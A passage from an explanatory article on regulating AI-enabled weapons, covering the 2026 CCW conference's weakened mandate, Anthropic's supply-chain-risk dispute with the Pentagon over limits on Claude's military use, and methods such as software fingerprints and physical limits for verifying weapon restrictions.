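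On 29 October 2026, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, for a resolution urging the CCW to start negotiating an instrument. The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against it (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The vote overstates support for a treaty because "an instrument" need not be binding. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

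Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Austria argues that without common rules each country will interpret the law in its own way. It said in September that another mandate just to discuss the subject would not settle anything.

The United States prefers voluntary norms, and argued in a 2018 paper that automated targeting could help weapons hit military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. Russia argues that existing law already covers these weapons, that they have humanitarian advantages, and that each state should decide how to keep them under human control.

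The American argument is a reasonable objection to a total ban but a much weaker objection to limits on time and area, because those limits would not make the targeting software less accurate. Under Russia's position, each state could choose between restrictions and compliance software, or decide that a commander's order is enough control.

Some governments' positions are less clear. Britain welcomed the September report and wanted a new mandate that could win broad support. China said it supported developing rules within the CCW and wanted a mandate acceptable to everyone. Neither government committed to a binding treaty in its statement.

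### What the November conference decided

The CCW's review conference met in Geneva from 16 November. The seven leading countries had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the relevant committee, suggested a slower timetable of 15 days in both 2027 and 2028.

According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a newsletter that favours a treaty, most states at first backed a binding protocol by 2028, but supporters gave up one phrase after another to win over both countries. The proposed "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning on 21 November, the text still told states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate"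 had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". According to Jurist, the expert group will draft it in 2027 and 2028, then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The mandate favours neither design, since it no longer mentions restrictions and has never mentioned compliance software.

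*'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (The News International, 2026) reports that the Swiss chair called the deal a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks, and that one diplomat from a country that wanted new law said it was "disappointing but could have been much worse". The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty.

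A binding CCW protocol in 2028 now looks unlikely, because the states that removed the word "negotiate" can also block the result. A non-binding text seems more likely, and it could still influence how armies write their own rules.

Supporters could instead negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as states did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. They would then not need Russia or the United States to agree. But the treaty would bind only the states that joined, and the countries most likely to stay out include some of the largest makers of these weapons.

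### When a supplier sets the limit

A company can also limit how armies use its technology. Anthropic, an American AI developer, asked the Pentagon for assurances that its model Claude would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

The courts have so far reached different conclusions about two designations. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the other, which was made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).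 On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

The majority's concern would also apply to compliance software from an outside company. If a supplier provided a language model to check attacks and kept the ability to update it, the supplier could correct a dangerous mistake or stop an army from removing the model's veto. But it could also change, in the middle of a war, which attacks the weapon would carry out. An army could avoid that risk by taking full control of the software, but then it could remove the veto itself. A built-in timer doesn't need its maker's continued involvement, though the army may be able to reset that too.

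A supplier's limit is also a poor substitute for law. It covers only that company's products, the company can drop it in the next contract, and an army may find a competitor that sets fewer conditions.

### Could an outsider check?

Neither the directive nor the UN drafts give foreign inspectors a way to check a weapon. The December draft encourages states to exchange information about their legal reviews while protecting national security and commercial secrets. It leaves each state to investigate its own incidents. In September, Türkiye recorded its understanding that nothing in the final report required states to share source code or training data.

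There is a way to check that software has not changed without reading it. A hash function turns a file into a short fingerprint, and even a tiny alteration to the file produces a different one. A state could give a neutral body the fingerprint of its approved software, and inspectors could later compare it with the software in a sample of munitions. If someone had altered a fraction *f* of a large stock, the chance of finding at least one altered munition in a random sample of *n* would be

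1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

If 5% of the munitions had been altered, checking 59 would give a 95% chance of finding at least one altered one. But the inspectors would need to read the memory directly or use a tamper-resistant chip, because altered software could report the old fingerprint. The army could also install a different version the day after the inspectors left.

Inspectors also cannot tell from a matching fingerprint whether the approved software works. They would have to test that version themselves, and if a state retrained its software every few weeks, they would have to test it again each time. States have good reason to resist such testing, since the results could show an enemy how to fool the weapon.

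A restricted weapon's settings are easier to understand than legal compliance software, but just as easy to change. After an inspection, a crew could reset a munition's timer from fifteen minutes to three hours. One remedy is to make a sealed record of the area, time and target profile at launch, and to store it outside the munition, because the munition usually destroys itself. If a digital fingerprint of each record were sent immediately to a neutral body, that body could detect later edits by comparing the record with its fingerprint, though the army could still refuse to hand over the record.

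Physical limits are the easiest to verify. A munition whose battery lasts twenty minutes cannot patrol for three hours, however its timer is set, and one with only a radar receiver cannot pick out a person on foot. Inspectors can measure a battery and look for a camera, much as they can count and weigh submunitions under the cluster munitions treaty. An army can replace these parts, but modifying thousands of weapons takes longer than sending them a software update and is harder to hide. The army also can't use a munition with a short battery life for a longer mission at sea, where that might be safe.

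If a state refuses inspections, outsiders may have to rely on wreckage, as Ukrainian investigators did with the Russian drone from Zaporizhzhia. Encryption would have kept them from reading its target categories, but they could still have seen that it had no antenna.
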